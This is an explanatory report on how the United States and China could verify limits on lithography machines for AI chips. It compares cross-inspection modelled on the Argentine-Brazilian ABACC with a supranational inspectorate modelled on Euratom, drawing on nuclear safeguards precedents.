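# Cross-inspection or a supranational inspectorate: how the United States and China could verify limits on lithography machines

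## What would be inspected, and what are the two ways to organise the inspectors?

A lithography machine prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers, which factories then cut into chips. Every advanced AI chip goes through such machines dozens of times, and only a few companies build the machines. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI chips, or just to declare how many they could make, lithography machines would be a natural thing to count, and inspectors would have to go and count them.

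The United States and China have no agreement limiting lithography machines, and inspectors have never examined such machines under any treaty. Any account of how inspections would work therefore relies on precedents from other fields, the texts of other treaties and worked examples. The closest precedents are nuclear. Under the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), created in 1991, Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine ones. Under the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), the European Commission has its own legal powers and sends its own inspectors into the member states. Either could be a model for chips, but they would fail in different ways.

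### The machines

A lithography machine uses light to project a pattern from a master plate onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The chip factory, or fab, then etches the pattern into the wafer, adds material and starts on the next layer. Light with a shorter wavelength can print a finer pattern in one pass.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind. The better ones, called immersion machines, shine light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through lenses and then through a film of purified water on top of the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Almost every material, including glass, absorbs light at that wavelength, so EUV machines use mirrors instead of lenses. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describe in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) how a laser produces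 this light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million.

DUV machines can also make AI chips, so a limit that covered only EUV machines would miss the Chinese firms that rely on DUV. A fab can expose the same layer two, three or four times with an immersion DUV machine to print finer detail than a single exposure allows, a technique called multi-patterning. China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without a single EUV machine (the number is a label for a generation of chips, and smaller numbers are newer). The method is expensive, but Chinese firms have used it anyway. The American Enterprise Institute paper estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than that of the Taiwanese market leader, TSMC, and that as few as one in five of the chips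 are usable.

The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines, which the Dutch government has kept from China since 2019. ASML also ships about 90 percent of immersion DUV machines, and Nikon, in Japan, makes most of the rest. Canon, also Japanese, sells older kinds of DUV machine and a rival technology that stamps patterns instead of projecting them. Chinese firms, of which Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment is the best known, have long made only older kinds of DUV machine, but SMIC has now been testing a Chinese-built immersion machine, designed for 28-nanometre chips, on 7-nanometre work.

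### Why count machines at all?

Lithography machines are large, few and hard to move, whereas smugglers can carry chips in a suitcase. The machines also limit how much a fab can produce. The American Enterprise Institute figures allow a rough estimate of that limit. A common immersion machine prints at least 275 wafers an hour, or about 2.4 million passes a year if it never stops. A 7-nanometre chip needs about 80 lithography steps. If the fab performs the 12 most critical steps three times each, every wafer needs 104 passes, so one machine doing every pass could finish about 23,000 wafers a year. A wafer has room for perhaps 80 large AI chips. If only a fifth of them work, the machine yields around 370,000 usable chips a year.

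Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, was aiming for 1.6 million in 2026. On this arithmetic, a single machine could supply nearly a quarter of that. No machine runs every hour of the year, and a fab needs much other equipment, so the true share might be half as much or less. Even so, an inspectorate could not ignore a handful of missing machines. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese buyers took about 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024 alone, on top of a fleet they put at several hundred DUV machines.

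Counting machines has limits. The same machine can print chips for cars and phones, so finding one in a fab doesn't show that the fab makes AI chips. A count also misses chips that have already been made. Huawei, for example, drew most of its 2025 supply from wafers that TSMC had fabricated before American sanctions took effect. Many of the machines that matter most to American AI companies are in Taiwan and would not be on either party's list.

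### The inspector's task list

Since nobody has drafted the inspection manual, the list below is an inference from how the machines work and how nuclear inspectors operate. An inspector would need to establish:

- How many machines each fab has, compared with the number the state declared.
- Which machines they are. This means reading serial numbers on the frame and the main assemblies, matching them to the maker's shipping records, and fixing a tamper-evident tag so that nobody can swap one machine for another.
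- Where they stand. An EUV machine weighs well over 100 tonnes and takes months to install, but DUV machines have a lively second-hand market.
- Whether they run. Power consumption and the machine's own exposure logs would settle this, though the logs also contain commercial secrets that no fab will hand over gladly.
- What modules they carry. Owners upgrade machines after delivery, and a better wafer stage or new software can turn a tool for ordinary chips into one for advanced chips.
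- Whether there are any undeclared machines, meaning ones that the state should have reported and did not.

The item on modules is harder to inspect than it looks. The American Enterprise Institute paper argues that regulators can define a machine's capability by measurable properties: wavelength, lens aperture, immersion, and the accuracy with which it lays one pattern over another. But the paper is about export licences, which officials grant once, whereas an inspector would have to measure these properties again after every service visit.

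Undeclared machines pose a different problem, because a visit to a declared fab can show that the list is accurate but not that it is complete. To check that it is complete, an inspectorate needs outside leads (sales records, satellite images, informants) and some right to a challenge inspection, a visit that one party demands at a place it suspects. An allegation in June 2026 about an EUV machine in China showed that the issue is current.

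### What nuclear inspectors already do

In the nuclear field, safeguards are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections used to check that declared material or equipment does not go to a forbidden use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, applies them worldwide. A state declares its nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors audit the books, measure samples, seal containers and review camera footage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, have only made voluntary offers, under which the IAEA may choose among civil sites that they have listed. The agency now also inspects in the ABACC and Euratom countries, so the rest of the world does not have to rely on either regional body alone. It would have to rely on a lithography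 inspectorate alone, because the IAEA has no mandate over chipmaking and no equivalent agency exists.

Lithography machines are in one respect easier to verify than plutonium, because inspectors can count them. Plutonium comes as powders and solutions that have to be measured, and a few kilograms can go missing within the error of any measurement.

### Two designs

In cross-inspection, nationals of each state inspect the other state's sites. The working example is ABACC, although it also has a small permanent secretariat. A supranational inspectorate is a standing body that employs its own inspectors and has legal powers over its member states and their companies. The working example is Euratom. The two arrangements differ on four features.

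| | Cross-inspection (ABACC) | Supranational inspectorate (Euratom) |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the inspectors | Mostly the two states' own nuclear authorities, which lend them for missions | The European Commission, as its own officials |
| Whose sites they visit | The other country's | Civil nuclear sites in every member state |
| Who decides | A commission of four, two members from each state | The European Commission, under the control of the EU's Court of Justice |
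| What law stands behind them | A treaty between two states, which each state enforces at home | A treaty and regulations that bind companies directly |

Applied to chips, cross-inspection would put an American engineer inside an SMIC fab in Shanghai and a Chinese engineer inside an Intel fab in Arizona, each paid by their own government. A supranational inspectorate would send employees of a new organisation to both fabs, and they could demand records from SMIC or Intel without first asking Beijing or Washington. Cross-inspection is easy to imagine, though it would be hard to get Congress to accept the Chinese engineer in Arizona. A supranational inspectorate is harder to imagine, because both governments would have to let an outside body give orders to their most prized companies.

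Four tests help compare the designs, and one case involves all of them. Suppose an inspector at a declared fab finds a machine whose serial number is not on any list. The machine is an anomaly, meaning something she cannot reconcile with what the state declared. The inspecting body has not yet made a finding, which is its formal conclusion on whether the state kept the rules.

An inspector has legitimacy if her findings are believed by the host state (the one being inspected), the rival that wants the information, and other governments that may have to act on the result. She has independence if she can write down what she saw even when her employer or her host would prefer that she didn't. An inspector on loan from a ministry has good reason to report the other side's machine, but less reason to drop the matter when the explanation turns out to be innocent.

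Next, somebody has to decide whether to turn the anomaly into a finding or order a second visit. Decision rules set who votes on that and what majority they need. They should also include a default rule for when no decision is reached, for example that the visit goes ahead anyway. A body with two equal members is prone to deadlock, where it cannot make a decision its rules require, because the accused always holds half the votes.

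### The record holder in the Netherlands

If only the United States and China joined, both designs would leave out ASML, which knows the most about the machines. ASML knows what it shipped, when and to whom. It also knows a good deal about what happened afterwards, because immersion machines need specialised maintenance roughly every six months and, according to an American Enterprise Institute paper, ASML often does it on site in China. Its sales and service records are probably the best single source for an inspector checking whether a list of machines is complete. Those records belong to a company under Dutch law, and Nikon's and Canon's records are in Japan.

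A two-party body could request the records but could not compel anyone to produce them. The United States has some legal leverage over ASML because ASML's machines contain American parts, such as the light sources that its subsidiary Cymer builds in California. China has no comparable leverage and might well distrust records obtained through American pressure. The obvious remedy is to bring in the Netherlands and Japan, as members or at least as suppliers of data under a separate agreement.

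Tighter export controls could make verification harder. Fedasiuk and Torres want allied governments to stop ASML from servicing China's more capable DUV machines, so that the fleet wears out. A successful ban would also remove the outsiders who see those machines twice a year. No one outside China holds such records for Chinese-built machines.

### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

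Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December, first during Trump's state visit to Beijing, which Fudan University (2026) dates to 13 to 15 May. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed there to launch new talks on AI safety. Little else on the subject came out of the visit, and *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that neither side's readout explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. Washington eased some controls on AI chips around that time but kept strict controls on advanced lithography equipment, according to a contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, published by DigiChina, an expert forum at Stanford. The machines that an inspectorate would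 count are therefore among the things the United States has been least willing to bargain over.

The AI talks began in September during a round of trade negotiations, as China's Commerce Ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, and the two leaders formalised the dialogue. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying they agreed to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits (super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI), with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), matches this. Nobody explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz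 (2026) immediately pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Those questions were still open in mid-November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that the governments had not publicly said who would staff the channel.

Both sides' plans for the November dialogue concerned AI models, not hardware. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of sharing methods for testing models. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account tied to China's state broadcaster, listed common definitions of serious risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a chance for more countries to be heard. It also said the rules should settle what happens when a side fails to report.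 This is the closest either agenda comes to enforcement, but it includes no way to detect a failure to report.

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the overall relationship. Trump told NBC that both men favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also spoke out against strong regulation, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before the meeting, his administration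 had announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

None of these accounts provides for inspection of lithography machines or anything else. An incident channel depends on each government reporting on itself, and inspectors exist to check such reports. The next steps under public discussion don't include inspection either. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed on 24 November that the two countries turn to what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi's next chance to take up any of this is the G20 summit in Miami in December. Ng (2026) expected them to meet again there, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

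## How does ABACC inspect two countries that were once rivals?

Argentina and Brazil competed for influence in South America through much of the twentieth century. By the 1980s both ran nuclear programmes partly outside international safeguards, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some of the earliest proposals for mutual inspection came from abroad. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history drawn from archives in Argentina, Brazil and Germany, recounts that West German negotiators suggested a regional body in 1974, modelled on Euratom and to be called SUDATOM. An American congressman, Paul Findley, proposed mutual inspections in 1977. Brazil wanted neither. Trust between the two countries grew in other ways. They settled a dispute over dams in 1979, Brazil quietly helped Argentina during the Falklands War of 1982, and by 1985 both had civilian governments.

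In July 1990 the two governments asked their nuclear experts to write common accounting rules. Marco Marzo describes the process in *Afternoon Session*, the transcript of a 1996 talk in Israel. He had worked on the rules for Brazil and was by then an ABACC officer. The experts first planned for the two national nuclear energy commissions to inspect each other's countries directly. Nobody had mentioned a new agency or the IAEA to them. In January 1991 the countries exchanged lists of facilities and material and began provisional inspections, months before they had a treaty. The agreement they signed that July created ABACC. Inspectors would from then on report to an office staffed by both sides, so neither national commission had to judge its neighbour.

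### The 1991 agreement

The *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina and the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991) gives ABACC two organs, a Commission and a Secretariat. It is short, with 22 articles and an annex. The IAEA circulated it to member states as INFCIRC/395 (1991). The Portuguese text is in the *Resenha de Política Exterior do Brasil* (1991), the journal of Brazil's foreign ministry (Ministério das Relações Exteriores).

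ABACC is governed by a Commission with two members from each country. According to ABACC's list, one comes from the country's foreign ministry and the other from its nuclear authority. The Commission approves the inspection procedures and draws up the list of inspectors. It also informs a country of any anomaly found there, which the country must then correct.

The Secretariat, in Rio de Janeiro, runs the inspections. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), it has twelve officers, six from each country, and eleven support staff. Most technical departments pair an Argentine with a Brazilian. The two most senior officers alternate each year as Secretary and deputy. Because the office is in Brazil, the agreement made an Argentine the first Secretary.

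The agreement barely covers how the Commission makes decisions. Article XI requires the Commission to "issue its own rules and those of the Secretariat", but no article sets a majority or a way to break a tie. Under Article XVIII, the two countries must take disagreements about what the agreement means to "diplomatic channels", as there is no court or arbitrator.

The rules on inspectors are firmer. The agreement makes cross-inspection compulsory, and inspectors "depend exclusively" on the Secretariat during missions. For the rest of the year they work in their own country's nuclear industry, and a later section discusses whether this affects their impartiality.

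Under Article XIX, if one country commits a serious violation, the other may end the agreement or suspend it "totally or partially", and must notify the heads of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The agreement provides for no fines or intermediate penalties, so the injured country's main remedy under it is to stop the inspections that exposed the cheating. Either country can also leave on six months' notice without alleging a breach.

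The secrecy clause would cause trouble in a chip agreement. Article XIV forbids inspectors to reveal industrial or commercial information, even after they leave the job, but each country punishes only its own nationals, wherever the leak happened. If an Argentine inspector sold a Brazilian design, Brazil would have to rely on Argentina to punish him. Under the same clause, Intel would have to rely on China to prosecute a Chinese inspector who passed on its process data.

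Both countries also kept their national safeguards authorities, which stand between ABACC and the plants. Marzo counted four levels (operator, national authority, ABACC and IAEA) and found the arrangement complicated but workable.

### One inspection, from the list to the report

The two governments propose inspectors, the Commission approves them, and the Secretariat picks the team for each mission from the approved list. In 1996 the list had about 70 people, roughly half from each country and all part-time. Marzo and his colleagues tried to pair a safeguards specialist with someone who knew how to design or run the kind of plant being inspected. The specialist concentrated on the books and measurements, while the plant expert looked for undeclared changes to the facility. A lithography inspectorate would need the same pairing, because an auditor can match a serial number but is unlikely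 to notice that a machine's wafer stage has been upgraded since last year.

If the site is a fuel factory in Brazil, the inspectors are Argentine. They go first to ABACC's headquarters in Rio. According to *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021), the operations staff there brief them on the state of the plant and any discrepancies left over from earlier visits. The accounting staff give them working papers showing the inventory at the last inspection and every change since. The staff and inspectors decide together what to measure and sample, and the inspectors collect their seals, flasks and instruments.

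The operator accompanies the inspectors throughout their visit to the plant. The inspectors compare the operator's records with the reports it has filed, count and identify items, weigh some of them, and measure others with instruments that don't damage the material. They also test the operator's measuring equipment, then take samples, replace seals and review camera footage.

ABACC applied about 2,000 metal seals in its first four years. Marzo explained that in the 1990s, staff in Rio gave each seal a distinctive mark and photographed it before it left the building. When an inspector brought the seal back, the staff cut it open and compared the mark with the photograph. Tags on lithography machines would need similar treatment, since a tag that a fab could copy would prove nothing.

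Back in Rio, the inspectors write a report that must include their own judgement as well as their figures. They state whether the checks were adequate, which discrepancies they resolved and what should happen next. "We don't want robot inspectors," Marzo told his audience. Marzo and colleagues add that the report needs this detail because the inspectors are not permanent staff, so the people who follow up may never have seen the plant.

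Headquarters then evaluates the results a second time and tells the national authority what it concluded. Staff follow up discrepancies at once, with more urgency when the material or the plant is more sensitive. A discrepancy they can't resolve may become an anomaly, which the Secretariat reports to the Commission.

### Salaries, samples and workload

The inspectors' home countries pay their salaries, and ABACC pays their travel and a daily allowance. Marzo put the agency's 1996 budget at $3.5 million, excluding the inspectors' salaries. He described the allowance as generous and said ABACC's permanent officers earned about twice the usual pay for similar work at home, which he thought helped make them independent. But an inspector on a two-week mission still depends on her employer at home for her next promotion.

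ABACC has no laboratories of its own. It sends samples taken in Brazil to laboratories in Argentina, and Argentine samples to Brazil, so that neither country analyses samples from its own territory. Marzo said that moving the samples was difficult and expensive. In a chip agreement, the equivalent of a sample might be a copy of a machine's exposure log. Sending an SMIC log to the United States for analysis would follow the same principle, but it would also give a rival a record of how SMIC runs its production line.

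Marzo's figures for the mid-1990s and ABACC's recent ones describe an operation that has stayed small.

| | 1995 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 67 | 75 | 75 |
| Inspectors on the list | about 70 | 100 | 98 |
| Inspections | 144 | 112 | 119 |
| Inspector-days in the field | 683 | 543 | – |
| Inspector-days in all | 1,489 | 1,222 | – |

The 1995 and 2024 inspection counts aren't quite comparable, because the 1995 total includes five visits to check plant design, while ABACC counted its 61 such visits in 2024 separately. The 2025 figures come from ABACC's website, which also lists 45 surveillance cameras.

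Inspectors still spend more than a day on preparation and reports for each day at a plant. In 1992, when ABACC started, they worked about four days in total for every day at a plant. By 1995 the figure was 2.2, and in 2024 it was 2.3. Part-time inspectors who have to fly to Rio for a briefing and fly back to write up their results probably can't get it much lower.

The two countries don't receive equal attention either. Brazil has 25 of the 75 sites, but in 2024 it accounted for 387 of the 543 field days and 15 of the 17 unannounced inspections. Part of the difference came from the transfer of spent fuel from the Angra 2 reactor to dry storage, which kept inspectors at the plant almost continuously from April to September. The two countries are equally represented in ABACC's staff and Commission, but inspections go where the sensitive material is. American and Chinese negotiators would have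 to accept a similarly uneven split, because equal numbers of visits would make little sense if one country had far more of the relevant machines.

### Arriving unannounced

Unannounced inspections began in 1995 at a uranium enrichment plant inside a Brazilian navy base near São Paulo. The plant's centrifuges, whose design Brazil keeps secret, raise the share of the uranium isotope that reactors and bombs use. Military rank and neighbouring installations made these visits awkward, but the ABACC regime covers military nuclear sites as well as civilian ones.

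According to Marzo, once the inspectors announce themselves at the plant, the operator may delay them for at most two hours. If someone from Brazil's national authority gets there in time, he joins the inspection. Otherwise, it goes ahead without him.

ABACC's paired offices help keep unannounced inspections secret from the country being inspected. Marzo, a Brazilian, shared the planning department with an Argentine, who would tell him only that an unannounced inspection in Brazil was coming some time in the next four weeks. He learned nothing more until it was over. The team was an Argentine inspector and an Argentine ABACC officer. They needed about three days to travel and prepare, while the operator had two hours' warning. ABACC had not yet carried out unannounced inspections of this kind in Argentina, because the enrichment plant there was closed for reconstruction.

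Two hours' notice would be tolerable for counting lithography machines, because an operator could wipe a screen or lock a cabinet in that time but could not remove a machine. Argentines can enter Brazil without a visa, which would be harder for the United States and China to reproduce. If an American inspector had to apply for a visa before each visit to Shanghai, the application would reveal the visit in advance, so inspectors would need standing visas.

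A member of Marzo's audience objected, correctly, that these were not challenge inspections, because ABACC was arriving without notice at a site that Brazil had already declared. For undeclared sites, Marzo relied on goodwill. ABACC had once asked to see a large reprocessing plant near Buenos Aires that Argentina had stopped building. The site held no nuclear material, so Argentina had no duty to open it, but Argentina let the inspectors in. They confirmed that construction had ended and that parts of the plant were already dismantled. Asked what would happen if the press reported suspicious activity somewhere, Marzo said he was sure he would get access if he had a good reason, but admitted that he could not point to a legal provision giving him the right.

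A later summary of the system by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, lists "special inspections", which can involve additional places when routine information is inadequate. But in 1996, one of ABACC's own planners expected access to unlisted places to depend on how much political harm a country would suffer by refusing it.

### The operator who refused

Marzo recounted a case, without naming the country or the plant, in which an operator refused to give ABACC's inspectors information they had asked for. The inspectors returned to Rio and told the evaluation officers that they could not reach any conclusion about the facility. The officers informed the Secretary, who faxed all four members of the Commission. The member from the country's foreign ministry told his minister, who told the president, and the president ordered the people responsible to cooperate. A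 week later ABACC had the information and could carry out the inspection.

Marzo told the story to show how quickly a two-country system can act. The inspectors' message reached the top in two or three days. At the IAEA, he said, a problem goes to the Board of Governors, which may not meet for another three months, and a solution can take years.

The speed is impressive, but it depended on the president. The Commission passed on a message, and the crucial link was a commissioner from the inspected country who reported to his own minister. It didn't have to vote on whether the operator had broken the rules or impose anything. If the president had approved the refusal, the message would have arrived just as quickly but might not have changed the outcome. The episode is good evidence that ABACC can overcome a stubborn plant manager, but little evidence of how it would fare against a government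 that has decided to hide something.

### A second inspectorate at the same plants

The IAEA inspects the same plants under an agreement that Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed on 13 December 1991. The agreement took effect in March 1994 and covers all nuclear material in both countries. According to NTI, the IAEA would refer any violation it found to the UN Security Council.

The IAEA must verify ABACC's results with its own measurements and observations, while taking account of how effective ABACC is. In their joint work, each agency must reach independent conclusions, and both must avoid unnecessary duplication. Marzo said outright that these two principles conflict. An IAEA inspector who accepts ABACC's measurement saves time but relies on someone else's work, and one who repeats it duplicates the effort.

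In the early years, the IAEA strongly favoured working independently of ABACC. Five or six inspectors from the two agencies would crowd into a tiny laboratory that held a few kilograms of material, perhaps only natural uranium. Each agency put its own seal on the same container. IAEA inspectors brought their own radiation analysers from Vienna and declined to use ABACC's, until one of their own broke down and they borrowed one from ABACC. Marzo attributed some of this to 25 difficult years between the IAEA and Euratom.

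The IAEA was also cautious because South Africa had recently announced, while the agency was checking whether its declarations were complete, that it had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. The IAEA did not want to miss anything similar in South America. Inspectors had almost finished measuring the declared material in Argentina and Brazil by March 1995, but in 1996 the IAEA was still checking whether the two countries had declared everything, and it had set no deadline.

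Cooperation improved with practice. Marzo and colleagues report that by 2021 the agencies had agreed around forty sets of procedures for sharing equipment and planned purchases together. They now usually inspect together, with ABACC's inspectors coordinating the visit, but each agency still draws its own conclusions. A liaison committee of the four parties deals with problems. According to ABACC, the committee held its 24th meeting in Rio on 3 November 2026.

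How much the IAEA should rely on ABACC is still disputed. Marzo (2025), in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, complained that the IAEA had never seriously discussed how to use the findings of regional systems, even though Euratom and ABACC countries accounted for about 37 percent of its safeguards costs in 2023. Marzo had an interest in the matter, as one of ABACC's two senior officers. But the IAEA also has reason to be reluctant, since the more it relies on ABACC, the less its own conclusion adds for anyone who distrusts ABACC.

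### What inspectors may not see

The limit most relevant to lithography came up at the end of Marzo's talk, when someone asked whether the IAEA could visit a factory that makes centrifuges. Marzo expected both countries to refuse, because such a factory never handles nuclear material. He thought they would consider a request to visit a plant that had no nuclear material yet but could handle it, such as an enrichment plant under construction.

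Nuclear safeguards in the two countries track material. ABACC counts uranium and plutonium, and it checks a plant's design because the plant holds or will hold them. A lithography agreement would have to track equipment, and the nearest nuclear equivalent to a lithography machine is the centrifuge. Marzo's 1996 statement about IAEA visits was a personal expectation, not a rule of the ABACC system. Still, he expected a refusal from two governments that were on good terms and had already opened a navy base. Negotiators who wanted inspectors inside Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, or inside the American factory that makes ASML's light sources, could not cite ABACC as a precedent.

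Brazil has also limited what inspectors see inside a plant they are entitled to enter. In 2004 it refused to give the IAEA a full view of the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende. It had put them behind panels to protect the design. Late that year the two sides compromised on partial access that let inspectors follow the piping and confirm where the uranium went. This was workable for uranium because inspectors can measure what flows in and out of the centrifuges without seeing them. It would work less well for lithography, where inspectors need to identify the machine and the modules fitted to it.

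Many other countries have accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access, including to some places without nuclear material. It covers the manufacture of centrifuge components. When last reported, neither Argentina nor Brazil had one. According to NTI, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear technology, accepted the four-party agreement as an alternative for its own purposes in 2011. This made it easier for the two countries to go without the protocol, but it did not give the IAEA the rights that the protocol would have added.

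Submarines are another gap. Article III of the 1991 agreement treats naval propulsion as a peaceful use. While nuclear material is assigned to a submarine, the annex suspends inspections, reports and access to records for that material. ABACC only registers the total quantity and composition. Neither country has put a nuclear submarine to sea yet, but Brazil is working on one. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in World Nuclear News' *Grossi praises Brazil's contributions to nuclear development* that ABACC's importance would grow as a result. It is less clear how much its inspectors will be able to verify. An American or Chinese negotiator could easily ask for a similar exemption for fabs that supply the military.

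### What ABACC has never faced

By Marzo's count, ABACC had carried out more than 3,500 inspections by April 2025, over 350 of them unannounced. The Secretariat again found no evidence of a breach in 2024, and the two Argentine and two Brazilian commissioners have never had to decide whether one of their own countries broke the agreement. The most likely explanation is that neither government has wanted a bomb since 1991. If so, the record can't show how ABACC would perform against a government that did.

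ABACC's way of detecting hidden activity would be hard to apply in another industry. Marzo pointed out in 1996 that the nuclear community in the two countries was very small. He and his colleagues knew everyone with the skills to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and almost all of them were ABACC inspectors or advisers. Enrichment experts from both sides met about every six months. A secret programme would have had to recruit from the same circle without anyone noticing. Chipmaking employs far too many people in the United States and China for inspectors to know everyone with the relevant skills.

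ABACC has also never had to work between enemies. Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* repeats a description of Argentina and Brazil as "rivals rather than mortal enemies", and even the rivalry had faded by the time inspections began. Javier Milei, Argentina's president since December 2023, has openly insulted his Brazilian counterpart, Lula, and ABACC still completed its full inspection plan in 2024. This was a mild test, however, because neither country fears an attack by the other.

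ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries* lists continuous political commitment first among the reasons for the agency's credibility. Marzo, more frankly, told his audience in Israel that he didn't know what would happen if relations went bad. Argentina and Brazil had largely stopped treating each other as a military threat before they let inspectors in, whereas the United States and China would be starting inspections while still rivals.

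## How does Euratom inspect states on its own authority?

Six Western European countries signed the Euratom treaty in 1957, twelve years after a war in which Germany, one of the six, had occupied all or part of the other five. They gave the job of inspecting their nuclear plants to a joint executive, now the European Commission, instead of inspecting each other's plants as Argentina and Brazil later would. The Commission also serves the European Union (EU), and every EU country belongs to Euratom.

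*The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU*, by the legal scholar Anna Södersten (2019), traces Euratom's inspection system to a commercial problem. In the 1950s the United States was the world's leading supplier of nuclear material. To keep its exports in civil use, it wrote inspection rights for itself into its agreements with other countries. With a system of their own, Euratom's six founding members could buy the material without letting American inspectors in. The system also made it harder for any of them, West Germany in particular, to build a bomb in secret. But the Euratom treaty does not prohibit nuclear weapons, and France developed them as a member.

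### The powers in Chapter 7

Articles 77 to 85 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) set out the safeguards powers. Under Article 77, the Commission must make sure that nobody diverts nuclear material from its "intended uses as declared by the users". It must also check that members respect any promises Euratom has made to outside suppliers. A lithography treaty with a similar clause on declared uses would let inspectors check that a machine was where its owner said it was and doing what its owner said it did. Another clause would have to limit the number of machines.

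Companies have to supply information before any inspector arrives. Under Article 78, anyone who sets up or runs a nuclear plant must declare its basic technical characteristics to the Commission. Article 79 requires them to keep operating records and produce them on demand. Companies report directly to the Commission and notify their own government, whereas in ABACC's system they report through the national authority. Some governments have accepted this so fully that they have no safeguards inspectorate of their own. Södersten found that Germany and Spain leave the work to Euratom, while Sweden and Finland kept their national authorities.

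Article 81 requires the Commission to consult a state before sending an inspector there for the first time, but does not require the state's consent. That one consultation covers all the inspector's later assignments. Inspectors then have access "at all times" to all places and data, and to everyone whose job involves the materials, equipment or installations under safeguards. They don't need to suspect a violation, and Södersten points out that the Commission's power is stronger in this respect than in EU competition law. The host state may send officials along, but they must not delay or impede the inspectors.

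The right of access extends only as far as inspectors need it to apply safeguards to nuclear material. On a plain reading, the article still gives the Commission a better claim to enter an unlisted building than ABACC had in 1996, when Marzo could not point to any legal provision. But it would be hard to extend the article to a factory that makes equipment and never holds uranium.

If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission applies to the President of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue a written order itself and ask the President to approve it afterwards. Either way, the host state's authorities must make sure the inspectors get in. The Commission has no police force, so even its emergency order depends on local officials obeying it. A three-day wait could give a fab time to delete exposure logs or take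 out a module, but not to remove an EUV machine.

Inspectors report any infringement to the Commission, which may act against the state under Article 82, the company under Article 83, or both. Under Article 82, it can send the state a directive to end the infringement by a set date. It must inform the Council, where the member governments sit, but does not need the Council's approval. If the state misses the deadline, the Commission or any member state concerned can go directly to the Court. Södersten notes that this skips the stages of an ordinary EU case in which the state can submit its observations and the Commission then delivers a formal opinion.

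Article 83 allows four sanctions against companies, in order of severity:

- a warning;
- the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance;
- outside administration for up to four months, under a person or board that the Commission and the host state appoint together;
- the withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

The list of sanctions does not include fines. Only outside administration needs the host state's agreement, so a government could try to protect a company by refusing to agree on an administrator. The Commission could then impose a harsher sanction without the state's agreement by ordering the company to surrender its nuclear material, though it would again need the state to enforce the order. The nearest equivalent in chipmaking would be to disable a machine or cut off its spare parts. That could stop a production line worth billions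 of dollars, so an inspectorate might hesitate to do it over bad bookkeeping.

Article 84 exempts material that is being specially processed for defence, or that is in a military establishment after such processing. In *Commission of the European Communities v. United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Justice went further and ruled that military installations fall outside the treaty altogether. France, the other member with nuclear weapons, had supported Britain against the Commission. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had read the exemption more narrowly. ABACC has much weaker enforcement powers but does inspect an enrichment plant on a navy base. A US-China inspectorate modelled on Euratom could have strong powers over commercial fabs but none over a fab that either government had classed as military.

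### Who the inspectors are

The Commission recruits the inspectors and employs them as its own officials in its nuclear safeguards directorate in Luxembourg. There were 161 inspectors and 1,234 inspections in 2014, according to Södersten, who in January 2018 could find no public report for a later year. An account from 2003 put the totals at roughly 200 inspectors and 2,000 inspections a year. The workload has probably fallen further since 2014, because Britain, which has a very large nuclear site, has left Euratom.

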